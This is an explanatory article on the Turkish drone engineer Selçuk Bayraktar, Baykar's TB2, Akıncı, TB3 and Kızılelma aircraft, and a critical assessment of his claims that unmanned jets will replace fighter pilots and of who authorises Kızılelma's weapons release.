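# Selçuk Bayraktar on drones, artificial intelligence and autonomous warfare

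## Who Selçuk Bayraktar is and what Baykar builds

Selçuk Bayraktar is a Turkish engineer who designs military drones. He is chairman and chief technology officer of Baykar, a privately owned company in Istanbul, where he led the development of the Bayraktar TB2 and Kızılelma. The TB2 is a propeller-driven armed drone that a crew flies remotely from the ground. Kızılelma is a jet-powered unmanned combat aircraft that entered Turkish service in November 2026. Bayraktar also helps lead TEKNOFEST, an aerospace and technology festival, and promotes the National Technology Initiative (Milli Teknoloji Hamlesi), a programme and slogan for Turkish technological independence. He argues publicly that machines will replace fighter pilots and that Türkiye needs its own technology.

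### From MIT to the family firm

Bayraktar studied electronics and communication engineering at Istanbul Technical University from 1997 to 2002. An internship at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory led to a scholarship there, and he earned a master's degree in 2004. Baykar's *Selçuk Bayraktar*, the company's official biography, says his research in those years included flying small drones in formation and teaming aircraft with ground robots. He took a second master's at MIT in 2006. According to The Intercept's *How Turkey Defied the U.S. and Became a Killer Drone Power* (2019), an independent profile of Bayraktar and the Turkish drone programme, his MIT thesis dealt with landing small unmanned helicopters on ground too rough for an ordinary landing, and the method worked even against a vertical wall.

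Bayraktar returned to Turkey in 2007 without a doctorate. His official biography says he suspended his doctoral studies at Georgia Tech, while The Intercept reports that he quit them at MIT. He has been Baykar's technology chief since 2007 and its chairman since 2021, according to *Selçuk Bayraktar* by Fergani Space, a satellite company he also runs. In May 2016 he married Sümeyye Erdoğan, the youngest daughter of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

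The firm he joined made car parts. His father, also an engineer, founded it in 1984 according to The Intercept, or in 1986 according to the company timeline on bayraktartech.az. The timeline lists the firm's first research on unmanned aircraft in 2000.

Bayraktar's best-known early appearance came in 2005, when he was 26 and still a student in the United States. He persuaded a group of Turkish officials to watch a homemade drone take off by itself, descend and bounce along the strip into his hands. He told them that many of his friends were working on American military grants, and asked what he would work on when he came home. He said that if the state backed these drones, Türkiye could be "at the forefront of the world, easily" within five years. The officials were slow to agree because, according to The Intercept, much of Ankara, and above all the military, preferred to buy drones from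 the United States and Israel. Bayraktar was right about the direction but too optimistic about the timing, since Baykar delivered its first TB2s in 2014.

Video of the speech later spread widely in Türkiye. In *Fast, cheap, deadly*, a Financial Times report that El Cronista published in Spanish as *Rápido, barato, letal*, Pitel and Jalabi (2022) describe the same scene and credit the family with a talent for self-promotion.

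### Five aircraft

The 2005 prototype led to the Bayraktar Mini, a reconnaissance drone that a soldier launches by hand. Baykar's *Bayraktar Mini UAV* lists a maximum weight of 5.8 kg, a wingspan of 2.45 metres and a flight time of 100 minutes on an electric motor. According to Army Technology's *Bayraktar mini UAV*, it first flew in October 2005, and the Turkish Army ordered 19 in August 2006. The Mini entered service in 2007. Fergani Space's biography gives 2014, but that is the year the TB2 entered service. The Bayraktars also persuaded soldiers to take them along in the field and noted what the troops needed.

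The TB2 is much bigger, with a take-off weight of 700 kg, a 12-metre wingspan and a single 100-horsepower piston engine. It is slow, but it can watch an area for most of a day. In an endurance test in August 2014 it stayed up for 23 and a half hours, according to the trade site Naval Technology, and that November the army accepted six aircraft and two ground stations. The TB2 was armed a year later, and in a 2015 demonstration one flying at 4 km hit a target 8 km away with a Turkish guided rocket. Its use in later wars, above all in Karabakh and Ukraine, made Baykar famous.

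The Akıncı came next. It first flew in 2019, and Baykar made the first delivery in 2021. It has two turboprop engines, a take-off weight of six tonnes and a payload of 1,500 kg, ten times the TB2's. Baykar's *Bayraktar AKINCI* lists surveillance, strikes on ground targets and air-to-air missions among the aircraft's roles. Jennings (2026) reported in *Akinci UAS inducted into Turkish Army* that the Turkish Army received it in April 2026, after the Air Force.

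In 2021 Bayraktar described the TB3 as an aircraft that would fly from TCG Anadolu, a Turkish amphibious assault ship with a short deck. Defense Mirror, a military news site, reported its first flight on 28 October 2023. On 19 November 2024 it took off from the Anadolu and landed back on it, which Baykar says no unmanned aircraft had done before on a short-runway vessel.

Unlike Baykar's earlier designs, Kızılelma is a jet, designed to be hard to detect on radar and to fight other aircraft as well as bomb ground targets. The name means "red apple", which in Turkish tradition is a goal that recedes as one approaches it. Baykar published concept images in July 2021 and planned a first flight for 2023, but the aircraft flew early, on 14 December 2022, according to the company's *Direct hit on first strike from Bayraktar KIZILELMA*. In January 2026 Baykar promised the first production aircraft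 for the first quarter of the year, according to Army Recognition's *Baykar to deliver first Kizilelma unmanned fighter jet to Turkish Air Force* (2026), but it did not hand over the first three until 19 November, after 600 test and training flights.

### How a crew flies a drone

A pilot flies the TB2 remotely. At an air show near Istanbul in 2018, the pilot sat in a trailer near the stage while a giant screen showed the crowd the pilot's view from the drone's camera, overlaid with the drone's pitch, roll and altitude.

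In the field, the crew works in a shelter on a truck. Baykar's *Bayraktar TB2* lists separate consoles for the pilot, the camera and weapons operator, and someone who studies the images, plus an antenna platform that rises to 12 metres. Before the flight, the crew draws a route on a three-dimensional map and marks targets and no-fly zones, using software that Baykar's *Command, Control, Communications, Computer and Intelligence (C4I)* describes. Radio carries commands to the aircraft and sends pictures and flight data back.

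The aircraft does the moment-to-moment flying itself. Its flight control computer combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position, speed and attitude, a technique called sensor fusion. The autopilot, which is software on that computer, compares the estimate with the planned route and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. The system is triplicated, and Baykar's *Avionics subsystems* explains that the computer must detect a fault and immediately cut the faulty part out of the control loop.

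Radio of this kind needs a clear line between antenna and aircraft, so hills and the curve of the Earth limit its range. Péria-Peigné (2023), in *TB2 Bayraktar*, a study for the French institute Ifri, noted that the TB2 had no satellite link, so it had to stay within 150 km of its control station. The TB2 covers that distance in about an hour at cruising speed, so the radio link limited its range long before fuel did. Akıncı can also use a satellite, which removes this limit, and Baykar now lists communication beyond line of sight for the TB2 too.

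### One landing, three ways

If a TB2 were landing by remote control in a gusting crosswind, a pilot at a console would watch the screen, judge the drift and steer, and if the radio failed, nobody would be flying the aircraft. The Mini has a partly automated mode in which the operator uses a joystick and the autopilot helps.

Automation means that the aircraft follows fixed rules engineers wrote in advance. To land, it lines up with the runway, descends at a set angle and raises its nose at a set height. Likewise, when the Mini loses its radio link, it flies home and lands, whatever caused the loss.

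Autonomy means that a machine senses its situation and adapts to it without a person directing each step. When landing, an autonomous aircraft would use its own instruments to determine its position and the wind conditions, and adjust its approach. A more autonomous one might detect a truck on the runway and either abort the landing and try again or choose another airfield.

The border between automation and autonomy is blurred, because even a simple autopilot measures an error and corrects it. Systems differ in how much of the situation their engineers had to foresee. The TB2 falls somewhere in between. It can land without GPS or guidance equipment on the ground, which requires sensing, but people choose the runway and the procedure. Baykar calls this landing both "fully automatic" and "fully autonomous" on the same web page, so the company's wording is little help in telling the two apart.

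A drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. The TB2 can land itself, but its ground crew controls both its flight and its weapons, according to the wiki article *Baykar Bayraktar TB2*. Bayraktar's own research and one of his patents concern take-off, landing and manoeuvre. That expertise is good evidence that Baykar can build an aircraft that flies itself, but much weaker evidence that it can build software that picks targets.

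### How his words reach the public

Bayraktar speaks often, mostly to sympathetic audiences. On 28 November 2026 he took questions from the general manager of TUSAŞ, the Turkish aircraft maker, at an engineering conference the company held. Kartal (2026), in *Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar'ın teknoloji geliştirme hızını anlattı*, a report for the state-run Anadolu Agency, led with his statement that Baykar does as much innovation and testing in a day as all of Europe does in a year. A sceptical interviewer would have asked what unit of measurement he was using, since the comparison has none.

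TEKNOFEST gives Bayraktar a similar platform. TRT World, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, interviewed him at the 2022 festival. *Selcuk Bayraktar* (2022) likened his reception to a rock star's and wrongly said the TB2 has two engines. He also speaks at government events. In June 2026, Anadolu Agency covered his speech at the summit where President Erdoğan presented the national artificial intelligence plan.

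Foreign settings can be just as friendly. Bayraktar made the 2021 remarks about the TB3 in an interview with Azerbaijan's Ictimai TV, which Daily Sabah's *Turkish drone maker Baykar working on unmanned fighter jets* (2021) relayed. Azerbaijan had just used TB2s to win a war, and its president had decorated Bayraktar four days earlier. The head of the Ukrainian president's office also brought him a medal on a visit to Türkiye in October 2022. Some of Bayraktar's statements involve no interviewer, such as his social media posts and *A Cross-Generational Expedition to the Future*, his essay on the National Technology Initiative.

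In its press releases, Baykar (2026) announced six weapons tests between July and November of that year, all of them hits. The list of successes may be accurate, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Newspapers and news agencies base stories on such releases. Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* relied on one to report that Türkiye had become the first country to bring an unmanned fighter into service. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) covered the same delivery and pointed out that China had put its GJ-11, also a jet-powered combat drone, into service in 2025. Baykar's claim to a first therefore depends on a definition of "fighter" that excludes the Chinese aircraft.

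Translation also introduces errors. In August 2025 Bayraktar discussed Kızılelma production live on CNN Türk. Cherevko (2025), in *Türkiye launches Kızılelma drone production with Ukrainian AI-322F engine*, relied on two Ukrainian outlets' accounts of his remarks and reported that a "sixth prototype" was on the production line. UATV's *Turkey Begins Serial Production of Kizilelma Combat Drone* has nearly the same statement, but credits it to an interview with a different outlet and quotes him as saying "the sixth KIZILELMA". Whether he meant a prototype or a production aircraft affects any judgment of how close Kızılelma was to service. The Turkish original is the only safe source for his exact wording.

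Bayraktar rarely faces hard questions, partly because asking them in Türkiye has been risky. In August 2017 a drone strike in Hakkari province killed Mehmet Temel, a construction worker whose family says he was at a picnic. The provincial government called him a collaborator of terrorists. An opposition lawmaker, Sezgin Tanrıkulu, said Temel and his companions were civilians, and The Intercept reports that prosecutors then threatened to investigate Tanrıkulu. The lawyers who documented the strike faced a case for insulting the Turkish nation. The shortage of criticism in the Turkish press is therefore poor evidence that Bayraktar's claims have survived scrutiny.

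### Two Bayraktars

Selçuk's brother Haluk is Baykar's chief executive. He studied industrial engineering in Ankara and financial engineering at Columbia University, and joined the firm in 2004 as an engineering manager. Baykar's *Haluk Bayraktar* describes his work on the business side: investment, supply chain, the chairmanship of the Italian aircraft maker Piaggio Aerospace and a joint venture with Leonardo, the Italian defence group. Roughly, Selçuk is responsible for what the aircraft can do and Haluk for making and selling them, although the brothers wrote several early technical papers together.

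Haluk often appears on Turkish television and gives long interviews abroad, including Atlantic Council's *Q&A with Haluk Bayraktar*. He and Selçuk talk about the same aircraft, and reporters tend to shorten both men's names to "Bayraktar". Early in 2026, Selçuk said he expected Kızılelma to join the inventory "soon", in Hürriyet Daily News' *Kızılelma unmanned combat aircraft to enter service this year* (2026). In May, Haluk promised the first serial deliveries "within this year", in Daily Sabah's *Baykar aims to begin serial deliveries of Kızılelma this year* (2026). In July, Selçuk forecast that unmanned aircraft would replace all of the world's 15,000 warplanes within 30 years, in Haberler's *Bayraktar* (2026), which identifies him in the text but gives only his surname in the headline.

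## The argument that machines will replace fighter pilots

Bayraktar made his fullest case for unmanned fighters in the summer of 2026, to politicians from NATO countries touring Baykar's technology centre in Istanbul. He told them that unmanned aircraft would replace the world's 15,000 or so fighters, "probably within 30 years". Sabah's *Selçuk Bayraktar, NATO parlamenterlerine KIZILELMA'yı anlattı* (2026) reported the talk at length on 2 July, from an Anadolu Agency story.

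Bayraktar almost certainly addressed one group, although the coverage can look like reports of two. Two days before the 2 July story, Anadolu Ajansı's *NATO Parlamenter Zirvesi'ne katılan meclis başkanları Baykar Milli Teknoloji Merkezi'ni ziyaret etti* (2026) covered a tour by speakers of parliament. Both stories name the same Turkish host and describe the tour in an identical sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *Kurtulmuş to host NATO parliamentary summit in Istanbul* listed a Baykar tour in the programme of a summit on 28 and 29 June, and the expected guests included the president of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, who led the delegation in the 2 July story. *Μπαϊρακτάρ* (2026), from the Cypriot outlet SigmaLive, also reports that he made the remarks to the speakers of parliament at the summit. Bayraktar therefore spoke on 29 or 30 June, and 2 July is only the date of publication.

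### Kasparov and the dogfight

Bayraktar compared Kızılelma to the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He said that machine was the size of a refrigerator, and that now his phone can beat Kasparov, so the contest has lost its meaning. His history is roughly right, though IBM's Deep Blue won the match 29 years before the talk, in 1997, rather than the 20 he gave. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster strength. He wants his listeners to infer that once a machine matches the best human at a skill, cheap machines soon outperform every human.

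Chess suits a computer unusually well, though. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practice on millions of games identical to real ones. A fighter pilot may not know how many opponents there are or where they are. The enemy jams radar and radio, sends decoys, and keeps the true range of its missiles secret, so no simulator is exact. Software can win despite hidden information, as it did against professional poker players in 2017, but poker, unlike war, has fixed rules and can be simulated exactly.

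In August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot and won all five rounds. The set-up favoured the software because the duels were one against one, at close range and with guns only, and the program received exact data on its opponent's position. It also took head-on gun shots that air forces forbid in training because of the risk of collision.

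DARPA and the US Air Force then put this kind of software in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could take over. It made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a piloted F-16, closing to within 2,000 feet, and the safety pilots did not have to take over. The flights are good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but the Air Force published no score, so they don't show that it beats a good pilot.

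Modern air combat mostly happens beyond visual range, where sensors are needed to find a target. Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German AI company, tested AI in this kind of combat in May and June 2025. On three flights, Helsing's software, Centaur, flew a Gripen E fighter through mock long-range engagements and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, and the engineers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles and withheld some of the data on the other aircraft. This is closer to war than a gun duel is. But three flights are very few, both companies sell what they were testing, and fighting one known opponent is very different from fighting several hidden ones that use decoys and live jamming.

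Bayraktar also criticized the latest *Top Gun* film, whose message, he said, was that human strength would defeat the machine. He disagreed, saying the machine already does the job. The trials support him best on close-range dogfights, which the films are famous for.

He was less impressed by artificial intelligence in general. He told the same visitors that AI is really advanced algorithms and that computers understand nothing, according to *Selçuk Bayraktar KIZILELMA'yı NATO'ya Tanıttı* (Kalaycı, 2026). The two remarks are compatible for chess, since Deep Blue won without understanding anything. They are harder to reconcile in war, where an aircraft will sooner or later meet a situation its engineers did not foresee.

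### What the pilot costs

"The human element is really the most expensive item," Bayraktar told the delegation. This is wrong if it refers to the price of training. RAND, the American research institute, estimated in 2019 that training a new pilot to basic qualification cost about $5.6 million on the F-16 and about $10 million on the F-35A. An F-35A itself costs more than $80 million.

He has a better case if the human element includes the flying that keeps a pilot in practice. His brother Haluk said in the Atlantic Council interview that flying an F-16 costs at least $20,000 an hour. At that rate, a pilot who trains for 180 hours a year would cost $3.6 million in flying annually and $72 million over a 20-year career, which is close to the price of the aircraft.

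Haluk compared the $20,000 with "several hundred dollars" an hour for the TB2. Most of that gap comes from the type of aircraft. The TB2 is a light propeller aircraft, and a piloted one of that size would also be cheap to fly. A fair test would compare Kızılelma with a piloted jet of similar weight and equipment. Haluk did point to one saving that comes from having no pilot on board. Rules that protect human life make designers of piloted aircraft conservative, so they keep mechanical gyroscopes where Baykar can use cheaper chip-based sensors, and each change takes longer to certify.

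Bayraktar made a related point in 2022, before Kızılelma had flown. In Ukrinform's *Bayraktar powered by Ukrainian engine to be more efficient than fifth-generation fighters*, he says that commanders can't always risk a pilot's life, whereas the loss of a "robot aircraft" is "not so significant". This is politically plausible. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that a person on board would have made a big difference. For the same reason, an enemy may be more willing to shoot down an aircraft that has no pilot.

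Losing an unmanned aircraft can still be expensive. Plakoudas and Sofitis, writing in the RUSI Journal, a British defence periodical, quote an estimate that fixed-wing drones lasted about six flights on average in the first months of the war in Ukraine. That figure covers drones in general, many of them small and cheap. A jet with a hypothetical price of $20 million that lasted six flights would cost more than $3 million a flight, excluding fuel. An air force can treat an aircraft as expendable only if it can afford to replace it, and a stealthy jet with a good radar may be too expensive for that.

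### Nine aircraft in ten

Bayraktar said that 90% of all jet flights are training flights, so that out of ten aircraft, only one is left to fight. He argued that a computer needs no training, so all ten unmanned aircraft would be available.

Bayraktar treats a share of flying hours as if it were a share of aircraft. If an air force has ten fighters and flies each for 200 hours a year, the fleet flies 2,000 hours, of which 1,800 might be training and 200 patrols and other operations. When war breaks out, training stops, and the aircraft that flew those 1,800 hours can fight. If maintenance keeps 70% of the fleet ready at any time, seven aircraft are available on the first day, and there would still be seven if training had taken up only 10% of the hours. Air forces do keep some fighters in training units, and unmanned fleets might free many of those, but nowhere near nine-tenths of all fighters.

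The real saving is in wear, fuel and instruction. An airframe built to last 8,000 hours reaches its limit after 40 years at 200 hours a year, and 7,200 of those hours go to training. If an unmanned fighter flew only 50 hours a year, for checks and exercises, the fleet of ten would fly 500 hours instead of 2,000. At $20,000 an hour, that would save $30 million a year, or somewhat less in practice, because part of the hourly cost covers mechanics and bases that the air force would need anyway. The saving would be largest on aircraft carriers, an example Haluk gave. Carrier pilots must fly constantly to stay qualified for deck landings, perhaps 50 training flights a day for a ship, while an automatic landing system would not need that practice.

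Fifty hours may be too few, because operators, mechanics and commanders have to practice with the aircraft even if its software needs no practice. The software also has to be proven in flight, as Kızılelma's was over 600 flights before delivery.

### Copying a skill

Bayraktar said it takes perhaps ten years to train a combat pilot, while a software update copies a skill from one aircraft to another in microseconds. Ten years is about right for an experienced flight leader, but a junior wingman takes two or three. The contrast holds either way, and it is the strongest part of his argument. An air force that loses a hundred veteran pilots can't replace them during the war, but one that loses a hundred unmanned aircraft keeps the skill and only has to replace the aircraft.

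Copying software also spreads its weaknesses. Unlike a hundred pilots, who make different mistakes, a hundred aircraft with the same software make the same one, and an enemy who discovers it can use it against the whole fleet. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find blind spots in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by leading it into a kind of encirclement that it misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then learned the technique and beat a top Go program without a computer's help. An air force could correct such a fault quickly once it knew of it, but it might have to lose aircraft to find out. Testing the correction before sending it to every fighter would also take much longer than microseconds.

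### "Nobody" foresaw the TB2

One visitor pointed out that most air forces do not yet see unmanned fighters as an option, and asked how long that would take to change. Bayraktar replied that armies prepare for what happened last time. He said that nobody, including military analysts and senior officers, foresaw the success of the TB2 or of FPVs, the small drones that a pilot steers through video goggles.

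He is largely right about how experts viewed the TB2. A 2015 RAND commentary listed as a myth the idea that armed drones would transform warfare worldwide. According to a 2022 profile of Bayraktar reposted by Low (2022), analysts had expected slow, low-flying drones to be of little use in conventional combat. But some buyers saw the potential early. Haluk says Ukraine ordered its TB2s in 2018, two years before the war that made the drone famous.

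That war was fought in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Daily Sabah credits the TB2 with giving Azerbaijan an advantage in finding and destroying Armenian armoured vehicles, howitzers and Russian-made air defence systems. Oryx, a group that counts losses from photographs and videos, documented 146 Armenian tanks destroyed by all weapons, not just the TB2. Azerbaijan also had Israeli attack drones, and many of Armenia's air defences were old Soviet models. Even so, Rich Outzen, a former State Department specialist on Turkey, called the change an operational revolution of a kind that happens "once every thirty or forty years".

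In November 2021 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that TB2s could be a "game changer" for Ukraine. Ukrainian crews destroyed Russian vehicles with them after the invasion of February 2022, and that May they reportedly hit boats near Snake Island in the Black Sea. But the TB2 largely disappeared from the fighting once Russian forces organised their air defences and jamming, with up to ten electronic warfare systems for every 20 km of front. Plakoudas and Sofitis conclude that it achieved less in Ukraine than expected, and note that, paradoxically, Baykar had its best sales ever in the same year.

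Experts underrated the TB2 in 2015, and some overrated it in 2021. These errors support Bayraktar's complaint about military forecasting, but they are not evidence for his own forecast, which runs to 2056. The TB2 is also a weak precedent for replacing fighter pilots, because it still has a pilot on the ground. It attacked vehicles, guns and boats, and never had to defeat a fighter. Its record shows that an army can gain from taking the pilot out of the aircraft, but that a competent enemy can quickly undo much of that gain.

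### Robots and generations

Air forces sort jet fighters into generations. The fifth, which includes the F-35, combines stealth with sensors that merge their data into one picture, and several countries are now developing a sixth. Bayraktar told the delegation that Kızılelma is a robot, "a different species" that belongs to none of these generations, nor to a seventh, and that people should not compare it with these fighters.

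Yet Bayraktar also said that Kızılelma can do everything a piloted fighter can, and more. It falls short of the F-35A in speed and payload. The 2022 specifications in the Ukrinform report gave Kızılelma a top speed of 800 km/h and a payload of 1.5 tonnes, while an F-35A flies at 1.6 times the speed of sound and can carry about eight tonnes. Baykar plans faster versions, and a slower aircraft may still win if it is hard to detect and carries a good missile. But commanders will have to judge Kızılelma by its range, speed, sensors and weapons, like any other fighter, because their enemies will be flying piloted ones.

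In 2022 Bayraktar said the world would have switched to unmanned fighters ten years earlier if governments had not sunk so much money into fifth-generation aircraft. Sunk investment and military habit surely play a part, but the technology was also limited. Remotely flown jets were possible in 2012, but they would have depended on a radio link that an enemy could jam, and no software could have carried on the fight without it. Software did not beat a fighter pilot in DARPA's simulator until 2020.

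### Piloted fighters with unmanned partners

After the Karabakh war, Bayraktar said that the world was building its last manned warplanes. Britain, Italy and Japan have since launched the Global Combat Air Programme to build a piloted fighter, in December 2022, and the United States announced another, the F-47, in March 2025. Both fighters are meant to fly with loyal wingmen, unmanned aircraft that accompany a piloted fighter and take over some of its tasks, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles. In 2023 the US Air Force was planning for about 1,000 loyal wingmen, two for each of 500 piloted fighters.

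The case for keeping one pilot in the group rests largely on communications. A link from a distant ground station is easy to jam, and an aircraft that loses it must go home or fight without human control. A pilot flying near the uncrewed wingmen can use a short, directional link, see much of what their sensors detect, and decide whether to fire. Air forces can also add wingmen to the fighters they already own. In December 2025 an MQ-28, a wingman that Boeing developed in Australia, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile while working with a piloted fighter and a radar aircraft. The target did not fight back, but the test showed how crewed and uncrewed aircraft can divide the work.

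Baykar wants to go further. Haluk said that Kızılelma could in theory accompany piloted fighters but that the company does not see it as a loyal wingman. It envisions a fleet that operates on its own under a few controllers. Baykar and the American planners are closer than Bayraktar's talk of species suggests, since the American plan already had unmanned aircraft outnumbering piloted ones by two to one. They disagree about whether fighter pilots can be replaced entirely. That depends on how well the software copes when the links fail, which the trials so far have tested least.

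Haluk is also the more careful forecaster. In the same interview, given in June 2025 according to Daily Sabah's *CEO of Türkiye's drone magnate foresees transition to unmanned systems* (2025), he said there were about 13,000 piloted fighters and expected unmanned systems to replace them "eventually". He gave no deadline and conceded that "one cannot prove that point just yet". He thought three to five unmanned aircraft might replace each piloted fighter.

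That ratio makes his brother Haluk's deadline look demanding. Replacing 15,000 fighters one for one over 30 years would take 500 aircraft a year, and replacing each with three to five would take 1,500 to 2,500. Haluk put Baykar's output at 250 TB2s and 50 Akıncıs a year, all of them propeller aircraft. Other manufacturers would share the work, so the deadline isn't impossible, but air forces would also have to scrap many piloted fighters early. A jet delivered in 2026 can easily fly until the 2060s, and the United States plans to keep its F-35s until 2088.

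Türkiye is buying piloted fighters too. It agreed in October 2025 to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain, and it is funding its own piloted fighter, Kaan. These plans would change quickly if unmanned fighters beat piloted ones in a war. Bayraktar told the delegation that the shift "will take a long time" and would come once a war had demonstrated what unmanned fighters can do. He added that Baykar would probably be the one to show the world.

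## What Kızılelma does by itself and who decides to fire

Kızılelma can take off, follow a route and hold formation without anyone steering it. It has also tracked an F-16 by radar and destroyed a jet-powered target with a missile, but Baykar has not said who gave the order to fire in those two tests. Bayraktar has said that people will keep control of armed aircraft, but his brief remarks don't cover hard cases such as a jammed radio link.

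### Take-off, route and formation

The evidence for autonomy is strongest at the start and end of a flight. In March 2022 Bayraktar told The New Yorker that autonomy was Baykar's expertise: "Push a button, and the aircraft lands." *How An Inexpensive Turkish Drone Revolutionized Warfare* (Low, 2022) reposted the interview. That November Kızılelma taxied and accelerated along a runway by itself. Janes, a defence publisher, quoted a Baykar spokesperson as saying that it went faster than planned, without any problems. The aircraft has since made 600 flights, but Baykar has not said how many of the take-offs and landings the software handled alone. Haluk Bayraktar told the Atlantic Council in 2025 that Kızılelma would also operate from short-deck carriers, but Anadolu Agency's list of the main tests up to July 2026 includes no landing on a ship.

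The best public test of navigation took place on 27 December 2025 at Çorlu, in north-western Türkiye, where two Kızılelma prototypes flew a combat air patrol, a flight that guards an area against intruders. According to Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA PERFORMS FORMATION FLIGHT USING SMART FLEET AUTONOMY* (2025), they followed "a predefined route", so people chose the route and the software kept the aircraft on it. The test does not support Baykar's conclusion that Kızılelma can perform air defence missions as part of an autonomous fleet, because the company mentions no intruder or weapon, and dealing with an intruder is the main purpose of such a mission.

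The same flight tested formation flying. To hold formation, an aircraft has to measure its distance from its neighbour, predict how the gap will change and continuously correct its speed and heading. The task is dangerous but suits software, since the goal is fixed and the error is measurable. Baykar calls its program "smart fleet autonomy" and says the two jets flew in close formation, but does not give the distance between them. Kızılelma had already flown beside an Akıncı in April 2023, and in May 2026 it flew autonomously in formation with piloted Italian M-346 jets.

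Baykar says the software lets several aircraft position themselves and carry out a mission "under a single leader's command", but doesn't specify whether the leader is a person or another aircraft. This matters because Haluk expects a few operators to run a whole fleet, with artificial intelligence helping with the "delegation of command". He did not say which commands he would delegate.

### The F-16 and the jet target

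On 19 November 2025 Baykar announced the first of two air combat tests. Two Turkish F-16s took part in the flight, which lasted an hour and 45 minutes at about 15,000 feet. One flew in close formation with Kızılelma and the other played the enemy. Kızılelma found the second F-16 with its Murad radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna, and locked on at 30 miles. It then sent the target's position and speed to a real Gökdoğan missile under its wing. The missile stayed on the wing, and a simulation calculated a direct hit.

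The test showed that the radar, aircraft and missile could exchange data in flight, but it was a much weaker test of combat. Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025) calls the F-16 "highly maneuverable" but does not report that it manoeuvred, jammed the radar or tried to find Kızılelma first. The software also did not have to tell friend from enemy, because the planners had assigned the two F-16s their roles before take-off. Baykar does not say who ordered the simulated shot.

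The live shot followed on 29 November, off Sinop on the Black Sea coast. A crew launched a fast jet-powered target, and Kızılelma detected and tracked it by radar, then fired a Gökdoğan from under its wing and hit it. The test plan again supplied the target. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) describes the firing as a single step, saying that once the radar had marked the target, "KIZILELMA fired". Reporters use the same phrase for piloted fighters, so it doesn't show whether an operator pressed a button.

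A person probably made the decision to fire. Bayraktar and the commander of the Turkish Air Force were watching from F-16s flying nearby, and they are unlikely to have let software choose a target in that airspace. But this is an inference, and a statement from Baykar would settle the question.

The human decision is over once the missile is in the air. A modern long-range missile flies towards the target's predicted position and then finds it with a radar in its own nose, whether it was launched from a drone or a piloted fighter. Software that decides whether to launch would be new, but neither test provides evidence that Kızılelma has it.

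Baykar also overstated how new the shot was. An American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller drone, had already shot down a target drone in a test in November 2017. Yet Baykar claimed that no other unmanned platform had achieved air-to-air firing, and Daily Sabah (2026) quotes Haluk as saying that an unmanned combat aircraft had hit an aerial target "for the first time in the world". Baykar's narrower claim, that Kızılelma was the first unmanned fighter to hit a jet-powered target with a missile made for use beyond visual range, may well be true.

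The other weapons tests were against ground targets. Kızılelma dropped its first guided bombs, the Tolun and the Teber-82, in October 2025. In July 2026 it hit a target with a supersonic missile, the JET-230, and released both types of bomb from its internal bay for the first time. Carrying weapons inside makes the aircraft harder to detect on radar. Anadolu Agency's account of these tests also leaves out who chose the targets and who ordered the releases.

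### Three aircraft in service

Baykar handed over the first three production aircraft on 19 November 2026, after they had passed their acceptance tests. Bayraktar called the project a "20-year dream" and said the aircraft would protect "every inch of our homeland and our skies", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. Al-Monitor reported that the United States and Australia were still testing comparable aircraft or preparing them for service.

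Bayraktar had led people to expect more than three aircraft. He told the Turkish channel Ülke TV that Baykar had built one production aircraft and aimed to build more than ten in 2026, Haber.aero reported. That target was for production, so some finished aircraft may still be with the company. The schedule had slipped before. In April 2023, he expected production to start in 2024. The first prototype built to the production standard flew in September 2024 (Jennings, *Türkiye flies first production standard Kizilelma ‘loyal wingman’ UCAV*), and deliveries took another two years.

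Baykar put Kızılelma's total flight time at just over 55 hours in November 2025, almost three years after the first flight, so most of the 600 flights must have come in the final year. That is a respectable pace, but the air force still has little experience of how the software behaves over time.

Indonesia has ordered 12 Kızılelmas, the first export contract, and Baykar aims to start delivering them in 2028. Daily Sabah paraphrased Haluk as saying in May 2026 that the company had waited to sign until it had finished testing and made its first deliveries in Turkey. That can't be right as reported, because the first deliveries came six months later.

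### From "highly autonomous" to "robot"

Bayraktar's language about autonomy has not moved steadily from caution to confidence. In April 2023 he described Kızılelma as "highly autonomous, under human purview of course", in Reuters' *Turkey's Baykar plans production of new air combat drone next year* (2023). Baykar (2023) apparently accepted the wording, since it republished the article on a company website.

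Four months later, he sounded more modest in an interview with the Demirören News Agency, reported in Daily Sabah's *Baykar CTO highlights role of AI in unmanned technologies* (2023). He said that Baykar was researching AI to improve flight safety and help aircraft perceive and understand their surroundings. The work was not meant to replace humans completely, he added, "especially on armed platforms". This is his clearest statement on the subject from an identifiable interview, but it describes the purpose of research in 2023 and is not a promise about what a finished aircraft will do.

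In October 2024 he told the TEKNOFEST crowd in Adana that AI's most significant use was the destruction of civilians, and compared it to nuclear energy, which people first used in bombs. He called it unacceptable to use AI to kill babies and spoke of the deaths in Gaza, according to TRT World's *AI's potential misused to destroy civilians, warns Türkiye's TEKNOFEST head*. His other example was the exploding pagers in Lebanon, which were hidden bombs and needed no AI. He condemned how others had used technology but did not say what limits should apply to Baykar's own aircraft.

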